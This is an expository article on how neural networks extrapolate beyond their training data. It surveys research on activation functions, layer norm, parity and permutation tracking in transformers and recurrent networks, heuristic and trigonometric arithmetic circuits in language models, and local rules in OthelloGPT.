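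The activation function that gives the smallest error beyond the training data depends on the curve. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports a test on the gradual settling of ground under a load. Networks trained on the first two years had typical errors of 2 to 3 mm over that period. When they predicted up to ten years, the error was 104 mm with ReLU and 32 mm with tanh or sigmoid. The tanh and sigmoid networks came closer because they level off, as the real curve does, but they leveled off too early.

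Networks can extrapolate better when their activation function matches the rule, but extra depth can undo the benefit. Xu and colleagues found that networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four. Each further layer of squaring units doubles the highest power of x, so a four-layer network can produce terms up to x⁸.

### Periodic rules

Far enough from zero, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line and a tanh network's output approaches a constant, so neither can continue a sine wave indefinitely. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit called Snake, x + sin²(x), which keeps rising in a repeating pattern. They proved that a wide enough network of Snake units can approximate any well-behaved periodic function on all inputs.

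This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the experiments in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training often raised the frequency of the units in Snake networks as far as possible and missed the correct periodic solution. When training could adjust the frequency, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function.

Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, kept an ordinary activation function and changed the input. They scaled each number to lie between 0 and 1 and gave the network its binary digits. The network trained on numbers below 0.7 and then had to continue a sine, triangle, sawtooth or square wave from 0.7 to 1. It succeeded when the full range held 24 cycles, and did fairly well at about 22.6. At 22.6 cycles,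 the error on the triangle wave ranged from 0.03 to 0.50 depending on the seed, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. At 17 cycles, the network did much worse on all four waves.

Powell and colleagues don't explain the success. It doesn't conflict with the results on rays, since a number above 0.7 is a new combination of digits that have each been both 0 and 1 in training. This also limits the method, because the network cannot go beyond 1, and if its training stopped below 0.5, the first digit would always be 0.

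### Drifting towards a constant

The examples so far have mostly involved a few numerical inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take images or text, with thousands of inputs or more. As the images or text became less like the training data, the predictions often drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three ways of measuring error, in both transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for images.

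Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to a narrow set of patterns that the training inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well and produce weaker activity, so the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant prediction.

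The drift can be useful. In one test, networks predicted the reward for each possible answer about which of ten classes an image belonged to. The correct class earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. Guessing without seeing the image would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. As the researchers added noise to the images, the networks abstained more often.

These findings seem to contradict *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities, which cannot grow without limit, and that many networks also rescale their internal activity. But a bounded probability can still be close to 100%, so this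 explains only part of the difference. The type of unfamiliar input probably matters too. Moving far along a ray makes an input's values extremely large, while rotating an image or adding noise changes its pattern but keeps its brightness in a normal range. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they don't yet know exactly when the drift occurs.

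A *layer norm* shifts and scales the values in a layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide trained network keeps its average output, over random initial weights, within a fixed limit for all inputs. With no layer norm, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit.

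They also trained networks of ordinary width to predict a property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, networks with a layer norm explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for networks without one. The two kinds were almost equally accurate on small proteins. The layer norm prevents enormous predictions, but it also made networks level off when the target was a straight line, which an ordinary ReLU network would have continued correctly.

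### A simple extension that is wrong

For every x above 4, the four-unit network computes 7x − 12, which is the wrong value. Few functions have a shorter description, so we can't blame the failure on the network extending the curve in a complicated way.

In ordinary notation, x² is simpler over all inputs than the network's function, which also includes four other pieces. But a ReLU network cannot compute x² everywhere, because its function has a finite number of straight pieces. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, similarly argue that the simplest ReLU function that fits data from a polynomial is not the polynomial, which is hard to build from ReLU units. They replaced half the ReLU units in each layer with units that either square their input or leave it unchanged, and the new networks extrapolated quadratic and cubic functions much better. The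 remaining ReLU units could still have fitted the training data, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias toward simple solutions, which now favoured the squaring units.

The theorems of Ge and colleagues apply only when the model that is right on the new range is also the simplest one that fits the training data. The ReLU network doesn't meet this condition, even on a limited new range such as 4 to 10. It could approximate x² there with more bends, but these would add complexity without improving the fit to the training data.

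Between training points, the same preference can work well. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studied the networks that fit a given set of points with the smallest weights. Hanin proved that these networks generalise as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, when the target function has limited steepness. Going beyond the data requires a stronger assumption about the target. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives guarantees for some very smooth functions, over a distance that depends on how smooth the function is.

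## Parity and permutations: counting in place of tracking the state

A ReLU network cannot continue a periodic rule indefinitely. This limit can matter even for parity, where the input is only a string of 0s and 1s, because a transformer can compute parity by counting the 1s and then working out whether the total is odd. The answer alternates as the total grows, so it is periodic, and the network may have learned it only for totals that were common in training.

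### Two ways to compute parity

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its *transition function* δ gives the new state, qₜ, from the previous state and the current symbol, σₜ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The automaton for parity has two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and starts in state 0. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. Other automata can track a walker's position on a line with a wall at each end, or the order of a few objects as someone shuffles them. In all these cases, the task is to report the state after each symbol.

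| Symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| State | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A recurrent network can produce the bottom row directly. It has to learn only four cases, one for each combination of state and symbol, and even short strings contain all four.

A transformer can first compute the number of 1s so far. If an attention head gives equal weight to every position so far, its output is the share of 1s, and multiplying that share by the position gives the total. For example, a share of 0.6 at position 50 means 30 ones. The MLP then has to turn the total into a 0 or a 1.

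Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, introduced this analysis and showed how an MLP can do the second step. For each total k, it uses four ReLU units to build a bump that equals 1 at k and 0 at every other whole number. Writing R for ReLU, the bump is

ψₖ(x) = R(4x − 4k + 2) − R(4x − 4k + 1) − R(4x − 4k − 1) + R(4x − 4k − 2)

The sum of the bumps at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99 gives the correct parity for every total from 0 to 100. For every total above 100 it gives 0, which is wrong when the total is odd. The MLP is a lookup table, like the one for doubling, and must grow with the length of the longest string. Liu and colleagues note that it would not have to grow if it also contained periodic units such as sin(x).

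### How many layers a shortcut needs

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way of computing all T states reached while reading a string of length T with far fewer than T layers. They also limit the width of the layers, since a wide enough network could store the answer for every possible string.

Their most general shortcut works with transitions instead of states. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, which for parity is either "keep" or "flip". The network can combine two neighbouring functions into one without knowing the state they start from. For parity, two flips make a keep. Each position holds the combined effect of the last two symbols after the first layer, the last four after the second, and the last eight after the third. Once a position's function covers the whole string up to that point, applying it to the starting state gives the answer.

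The span doubles with each layer, so a string of length T needs log₂ T layers, rounded up. That is 7 layers for 100 symbols and 10 for 1,000. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every finite automaton, with depth growing at most in proportion to log T, written O(log T).

Some automata need even less depth. A single transformer layer can solve parity by counting, however long the string, provided the MLP's table is large enough. To find other automata with constant-depth shortcuts, the researchers used Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem, which shows how to split automata into simple components. *Solvable* automata need only counters that wrap round, as parity does, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A transformer can compute each component in one layer. The whole network has depth O(|Q|² log |Q|), where |Q| is the number of states, so its depth does not depend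 on T. The MLPs still widen as T grows, because the counters need longer tables.

The automaton that tracks every possible reordering of five objects is not solvable. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can simulate it on arbitrarily long strings, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Computer scientists expect they are not.

### What the trained transformers did

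These theorems show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of length 100. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and the networks saw a few million at most, so they could not have memorised the answers.

For each of the 19 automata, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new strings from the same distribution. Most runs did worse. With two layers, the best network for parity scored 99.8%, while the median was 83%. Networks tracking five objects needed 13 layers to pass 99%, although the theoretical construction needs only 7.

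The researchers then tested parity outside the training distribution, using transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When they kept the length at 40 and varied the share of 1s from 5% to 95%, accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from half. It also fell sharply on longer strings of up to 128 symbols. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no errors on any of these tests.

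The transformers failed on longer strings partly because those strings used position numbers absent from training. Randomly shifting the numbering during training, so that it covered every position used in the tests, improved accuracy on long strings but did not make it perfect. A transformer that wrote down each state as it went and attended mainly to recent symbols did as well as the LSTM.

The LSTM and the transformers matched the same function in training, so the simplicity of that function cannot explain why only the LSTM computed it correctly beyond the training data. Liu and colleagues suggested that the transformers count the 1s and look up the total. A transformer that does this should fail on totals that were rare in training, and errors did become more frequent as the total moved away from its usual value.

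This evidence is indirect, because they did not trace the computation inside the parity networks. They did examine attention in a network trained on the walker between two walls. Some heads averaged evenly over the past, as a counter would, and others picked out the walker's latest visits to a wall, after which earlier moves no longer matter. Both patterns match the shortcut they had designed for that automaton.

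### Which totals the training data covers

A lookup table that gives the parity for each total number of 1s would rarely use its entries for extreme totals. In a string of 100 fair bits, the number of 1s averages 100 × ½ = 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A total of 75 is therefore five standard deviations above the average. Totals of 75 or more occur with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or in about 3 of every 10 million strings.

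A training set of a million strings would probably contain no total above 74. Liu and colleagues tested their networks on 2,048 strings at a time, and such a test has only a 0.06% chance of including one, so a network whose table stopped at 74 would look perfect on it.

If each symbol has a 90% chance of being 1, the total averages 90, with a standard deviation of 3. Nearly every string then has a total above 74, where the table has had no training. Fair strings reach a total of 90 with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

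The strings in the parity tests were shorter, but the result is similar. A string of 40 fair bits has 20 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Strings with 90% ones average 36, and a fair string has 36 or more about 9 times in 100 million. Longer strings also produce counts of ones that were impossible in training. About 46% of fair 80-bit strings contain more than 40 ones, which is more than a 40-bit string can hold.

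This calculation uses only the total, so it does not explain why the transformers also failed on strings with few 1s. The networks report the state at every position, and low totals are common near the start of a string (a total of 4 is typical after eight symbols). Yet accuracy was worse for unusually low totals than for unusually high ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate low totals with early positions. A total of 4 or less at position 40 is as rare in training as a total of 36 or more. Shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low totals, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits how attention counts. The head computes the share of 1s, and the MLP must combine that share with the position to get the total. A share of 0.5 at position 8 and a share of 0.1 at position 40 both mean four 1s, but only the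 first combination is common in training. Accuracy therefore depends on how well the training data covers pairs of totals and positions.

### When recurrent networks learn the rule

A recurrent network can also fit its training strings without learning to flip a bit. For instance, it could give each training string its own internal state (called a *hidden state*) and attach the right answer to each. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network on every string of up to 10 bits, followed its hidden state, and saw the network begin this way and then change.

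At first the hidden states formed a branching tree, with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network must treat them identically whatever symbols follow. Eventually so many states had merged that every transition led to an existing state, which made the network a finite automaton. Its errors on strings of all the tested lengths, up to 10,000 bits, then fell to zero at the same time.

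The training objective doesn't reward correct answers on long strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings require the same answer and the network gets only one right, moving the other string's hidden state towards that of the correctly answered string reduces the error. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if they require the same answers after every continuation in the training data. This held for all 103,460 pairs that merged. The theory also requires enough data and small initial weights, and some networks never reach the general rule.

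The training labels matter too. In *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022) trained LSTMs on a version of parity that counts 0s, and gave them only the final answer for each string. The networks scored 100% on new strings from the training distribution, but only about 66% on a second test. Half of that test was strings with an even number of 0s from the training distribution, and half was strings with an odd number of 0s from a different distribution, which were longer on average. If the networks got all the even strings right, they got only about a third of the odd ones right. Adding more training examples beyond about 2,800 did not help.

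Labelling the automaton's state after each symbol removed most of the errors. When the task was to decide whether the number of 0s was a multiple of 3, accuracy on the shifted test rose from 66% to 99%. For multiples of 5, it rose from 65% to 93%.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks these labels at every position. Van Rossem and Saxe's training set provided equivalent information, because it contained every string of up to 10 bits and therefore every beginning of each string, with its own answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training with a label at each step to training with final answers only, testing networks on parity at twice the longest training length. LSTMs were perfect when trained with a label at each step. When trained with final answers only, on lengths spread evenly up to a maximum, they were perfect if the maximum was 5, 10 or 20 but near chance if it was 30. Transformers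 were near chance with either kind of label.

LSTMs and transformers differ in many ways besides recurrence. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, isolated its effect by adding a feedback connection to a transformer, so that some of its layers receive their own final output from the previous token. They trained several eight-layer versions on the parity of strings of 3 to 40 bits. On 256-bit strings, two versions scored 100% with all three seeds, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50%. When trained without feedback, the same designs stayed near chance at 64 bits and beyond.

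Feedback helped with permutations only when enough layers were recurrent. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to track the order of five objects through 32 operations, each of which swapped two objects or changed nothing. After 256 operations, a version with four recurrent layers gave the correct order 97% of the time. A version with one recurrent layer was at chance (0.83%, since there are 120 possible orders), and so was the ordinary transformer, at 0.85%.

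Updating the feedback only once every four tokens barely affected parity at length 64, where accuracy was still 99%, but it reduced accuracy for five objects at the same length from 100% to 20%. This may be because the network must handle many more cases between updates with five objects. Four bits can occur in 16 combinations, while four operations on the objects can occur in 11⁴ = 14,641.

The difference also appears when the swaps are written in ordinary language. *PAR* (2026) reports such a test, with training problems of up to 16 swaps. At 64 swaps, a recurrent network that had learned to match its internal steps to the steps of the problem scored 79%. Networks of fixed depth scored at most 21%, where chance was 17%. All the models scored 95% to 100% on the original benchmark questions, which were no longer than the training problems.

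### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

Parity has only two states, so a network's errors reveal little about how it reached its answer. Permutations have more structure. Three objects can be in 6 orders and five objects in 120. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. A sequence of permutations combines into an odd permutation if it contains an odd number of odd ones. Finding whether the result is even or odd is therefore the same task as finding the parity of a string of bits, and the answer rules out half of the possible orders.

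Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to report the order of a set of objects after each permutation in a sequence of 100. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

The *associative* mechanism resembles the logarithmic shortcut of Liu and colleagues. Each layer joins neighbouring blocks of permutations, doubling the length of the blocks.

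The *parity-associative* mechanism first computes in early layers whether the overall permutation is even or odd, then finds the rest of the answer by joining blocks. With three objects, knowing the parity leaves three possible orders, and the second stage must choose among them.

Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by copying activity between runs, as He and colleagues did for parity. They ran the model a second time with only the first permutation of the sequence changed. At one layer of this second run, they replaced the activity at the first t positions with activity from the original run. If the model returned to its original answer, the information about the first permutation must still have been somewhere in those positions.

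In the associative models, the number of positions that had to be replaced roughly doubled with each successive layer, as expected if information moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length. The other models showed the same pattern when changing the first permutation left the overall parity the same. When the change altered the parity, replacing many positions at any of a range of middle layers restored part of the answer but left the parity wrong. By those layers, the parity had already reached the final position.

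The researchers also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a layer's activity. In the parity-associative models, probes could predict the parity from early layers. For three objects, a probe for the full order gave the correct order a probability of about one third in those layers, as expected if only the parity were known. In the associative models, probes could predict the parity only from the last layer or not at all.

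In a parity-associative model for three objects, one early attention head attended more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative model, no head did so at more than 3% of lengths. This is further evidence of counting, since selecting odd permutations is a natural first step in counting them.

All this evidence is consistent, but Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish every detail of either mechanism. It does exclude some alternatives. None of the models seemed to track the order one step at a time, and none used a constant-depth method for the whole answer, although such a method exists for three objects.

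Both kinds of model were accurate at the training length and became unreliable on longer sequences. Li and colleagues defined the *cutoff length* as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%. In associative models, the cutoff was the same for parity and the full order. In parity-associative models, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did, so the second stage failed first. Associative models generally had longer cutoffs for the full order than parity-associative models did.

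The same difference appeared in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. When training reached sequences of 25 permutations, all five models were perfect at that length. The two that went on to learn the associative mechanism could already handle sequences of up to 50, while the three that learned the parity-associative mechanism could not.

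Accuracy at the training length could not predict which models would stay accurate on longer sequences, but evidence about the mechanism each model had learned could. That mechanism can depend on chance, since changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which one a model learned.

### Exact shortcuts and learned ones

Liu and colleagues stress that a shortcut, in their sense, is a valid way to compute an automaton's states. If the table of totals is complete up to 100, a counting network is correct on every string of 100 bits, including those with 90% ones. In their view, the networks that fail have learned a shortcut only in part. A counting network relies on a count that the recurrent solution doesn't need, and its answers are reliable only for the counts that its training data covers.

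This reply is convincing for strings of the training length, where the only problem is missing entries, which more varied data could supply. It is weaker for longer strings, because the theorems of Liu and colleagues provide a different network for each length. A table complete for 100 bits has no entry for a total of 101. The logarithmic shortcut has a similar limit, since a seven-layer network can combine at most 2⁷ = 128 symbols.

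The associative models of Li and colleagues became unreliable at lengths far below the limit set by their depth. The main model has 12 layers, which could in principle combine 2¹² = 4,096 permutations, but the models' cutoffs were close to the training length of 100. The models were never trained to join blocks more than 100 positions apart, because their training sequences had only 100 permutations.

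A periodic unit would remove the need for a table, but counting by attention would still need more precision as strings get longer. One extra 1 changes the share of 1s by 1 percentage point in a string of 100 bits and by 0.01 percentage points in a string of 10,000. The rest of the network has to detect that difference to get the parity right. A recurrent network only has to distinguish 0 from 1, however long the string is.

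## Arithmetic and Othello: many partial rules added together

The transformers that counted 1s relied on a single table of totals, but language models seem to do arithmetic with many cruder rules, each of which only narrows down the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call this a "bag of heuristics" and illustrate it with the prompt "226 − 68 =".

### Votes for 158

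In Llama3-8B, one of the models studied, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and answers "226 − 68 =" correctly if 158 gets the highest score. Many of the neurons, the units in the model's MLPs, raise the scores of particular numbers when active.

One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It raises the score of 171 as much as that of 158, so other neurons have to separate them. If a second neuron raised the score of every number ending in 8, and a third did the same for every number from 140 to 160, 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised.

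| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three votes. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Some respond to just one of the two numbers, for example by activating when the first is even. These neurons often pass information to later layers instead of voting for an answer.

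### Tracing the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues examined four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without training them further on arithmetic. They used *activation patching*, which Li and colleagues had applied to permutations. While a model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the first prompt's answer towards the second's.

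In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. To check that this circuit was sufficient, the researchers replaced all activity outside it with the average activity over many arithmetic prompts. They measured the circuit's *faithfulness*:

F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none)

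Here s is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. It equals 1 for the full model because the test included only prompts that the model answered correctly. The term s_none is the value of s when every component's activity is replaced with its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep faithfulness high, which gave 3,200 important neurons for each operation over 16 layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule, such as a range of results or a remainder. It counted a match when the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covered, so a neuron could match a rule while missing many cases. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons,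 and they acknowledge that this favours patterns people recognise.

Ablation, or switching neurons off, provides stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fitted that type's rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other prompts. In a second test, for each prompt, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

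Llama3-8B still gets some of these problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got wrong with 50 it got right, to test whether fewer rules applied to the ones it got wrong. More rules applied to those on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. This could be because some neurons stay inactive when they should respond, or because they raise the correct answer's score too little.

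These errors all occurred with numbers from 0 to 1,000. Larger numbers take several tokens, and models that process one digit at a time may use a different method. The experiments are good evidence about how the models answer short problems, but they don't test larger numbers.

### Twenty rules for addition

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose a network has to add two whole numbers, and all its training examples have sums of at most 99. The network has ten range rules, one for each block of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on), and ten last-digit rules, one for each digit. Each rule that applies adds one vote to every answer that fits it.

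The correct answer always gets two votes and every other number gets at most one, so the twenty rules give the right answer for all 5,050 ordered pairs with a sum of up to 99. Their answers for larger sums depend on the rule for the nineties. That rule might be active only for sums from 90 to 99, or for every sum of 90 or more, and both versions fit the training examples equally well.

| True sum | Rule for the nineties | Range vote | Last-digit vote | Answer |
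|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Either version | 40 to 49 | Ends in 7 | 47 |
| 134 | Active only from 90 to 99 | None | Ends in 4 | Tie between 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 134 | Active from 90 upwards | 90 to 99 | Ends in 4 | 94 |

The second version is at least as natural for a network, since a single ReLU unit can switch on at 90 and stay on for all larger values. This version answers 70 + 64 with 94, which gets as many votes as a correct answer would.

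### Adding by rotation

A range rule is easy to build because it only compares a weighted sum with two thresholds. Detecting the last digit of a sum is harder because the digit repeats every ten numbers. Some researchers think language models find the last digit with a unified method based on periodic features. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a debate between algorithmic and heuristic accounts of how models do arithmetic.

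Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers as a helix. As a number increases, its representation moves along a line while turning around several circles. The models add two numbers with what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. On a circle with period 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so turning 6 steps and then 8 more ends at 4, the last digit of 14.

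*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why small networks trained on modular addition use several circles at once. A single circle gives high scores to numbers close to the correct one. In a simplified version, a circle with period T gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2π(a + b − c) / T)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and for any number that differs from it by a multiple of T. Adding the scores from circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 gives:

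| Distance from the correct answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods distinguish a number from its neighbours, and the long one distinguishes numbers that are ten apart. But these circles cannot distinguish 14 from 114. A longer period, or the position along the helix, could do so if the network represents it accurately enough.

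Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similar tie in Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?", it first added 6 and 8, then converted 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The copying also made 114 more likely, occasionally more likely than 14. Sums of months are always small, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit in these problems.

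The study also connects the circles to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer, which carried out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons formed separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron in the period-10 group can seem to follow a last-digit rule when examined alone, but the whole group represents a position on a circle.

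So the two accounts largely describe the same kind of computation at different levels, but they differ on how much the periodic features explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a mechanism that also includes other types of rule, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in various forms. They could change the model's answers by altering the periodic features, but only by making them ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the result.

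*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), which traces circuits in a language model, supports a division of labour much like the one in the twenty-rule example. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), it identified one mechanism for the approximate size of a sum and another for the units digit. For 47 + 38, an estimate of 80 to 89 and a last digit of 5 would leave only 85. If the estimate covered more than ten numbers, two candidates could remain.

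Calling the method an algorithm therefore doesn't settle whether it works for larger numbers. The circles in the table above follow one short formula but produce ties at a distance of 100, while a collection of separate rules is correct wherever the rules cover every case.

### Skills hidden by high accuracy

Zhao and colleagues studied how small transformers learn partial skills during training. Most of their networks had about 10.6 million weights and read numbers one digit at a time.

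When the networks were trained to add four numbers below 1,000, they learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last. Schools teach the opposite order, starting with the units and carrying to the left. Printing the answers backwards, with the units first, did not change the order in which the networks learned the digits.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much each digit helps predict the answer. A number that starts with 9 makes a large total more likely, so its first digit is useful even before the network can add. The last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the total when the other three numbers are random. It becomes useful once the network can partly predict the carry into the next place. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network's predictions of the lower digits then stayed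 close to random guessing.

The skills can also interfere with one another. In one task, the networks had to decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. They first learned to compare the thousands digits, but got worse at this for a while when they began learning to recognize equal numbers. They later became accurate at both.

Some of the interference remained in sorting. The networks sorted four numbers with an error rate of only 1.7% on ordinary test examples. Some of their errors mixed up the digits of two inputs, as when 6589 and 6682 turn into 6582 and 6689.

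To see when this happens, Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of list. In 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, the middle two numbers are in ascending order by their hundreds digits but not by their units digits. In 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, they are in ascending order by both. The correct procedure ignores the units digits in both lists, because the hundreds digits already determine the order. But the networks mixed up digits in 6.63% of the conflicting lists and 3.61% of the others, so the units digits seem to have affected the result. An overall error rate of 1.7% would not show this difference.

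Larger networks with 20 million and 100 million weights learned the digits of a sum in the same order, as did a language model with a billion weights already trained on text. Zhao and colleagues also gave ten open language models word problems with one to six extra amounts to add. All ten became less accurate as the problems grew, often because they left out an amount or counted one twice. The researchers note that this resembles the mixing errors but does not prove the mechanism is the same, since they measured errors and not the circuits behind them.

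### Local rules for a board game

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The trapped discs then change colour. The board starts with four discs, so a game has at most 60 moves.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only input is the list of squares played so far. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, although it is never given the rules or the state of the board.

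A linear probe can recover the board from the network's activity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports about 99% accuracy when the probe classifies each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move, or belonging to the opponent. Guessing from where discs were placed, ignoring colour changes, would get many squares right. But the probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so the network must represent many of the colour changes. A linear probe was only 75% accurate when the categories were black and white instead of player and opponent.

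The network has only eight layers, but a game can last 60 moves, so it needs a shortcut to work out the board. In 2024, researchers proposed that it combines many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

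Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 15 to 18 such patterns for each square and 1,036 in all. A network that represented the board perfectly and detected every pattern would therefore play legally in every position. Nikankin and colleagues similarly argue that a finite set of rules can be enough for Othello, where the board has a fixed size, but is unlikely to cover every possible sum in arithmetic.

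The researchers who proposed the local rules cautioned that they could not exclude a single succinct algorithm operating alongside them. The rules might even follow from a short description. A program can check legal moves with a few loops that repeat the same test at each square and in each direction. A transformer has to perform these tests in parallel, so someone who examined its neurons one at a time might see hundreds of seemingly unrelated rules. To distinguish a single repeated test from a collection of separate rules, one would have to check whether the neurons apply the same test everywhere or leave out some cases.

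Singh and colleagues tried to extract the rules automatically by training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees across several layers left the network's predictions largely intact. The remaining neurons may respond to more complicated conditions, or may be interpretable only in groups.

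The researchers then switched off the neurons that detected one pattern for a given square. The probability of a move to that square fell by an average of 0.062 in positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.031 where a different pattern did. These figures exclude the squares next to the centre, where the results were weaker. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of the positions that depended on the pattern, and in 0.76% of the others. The neurons contribute to predicting the moves their rules describe, but the network clearly has other ways to predict them. Singh and colleagues therefore question whether a single neuron is the right unit to study. They also cite later work that found larger circuits for colour changes, which don't fit the description of local rules.

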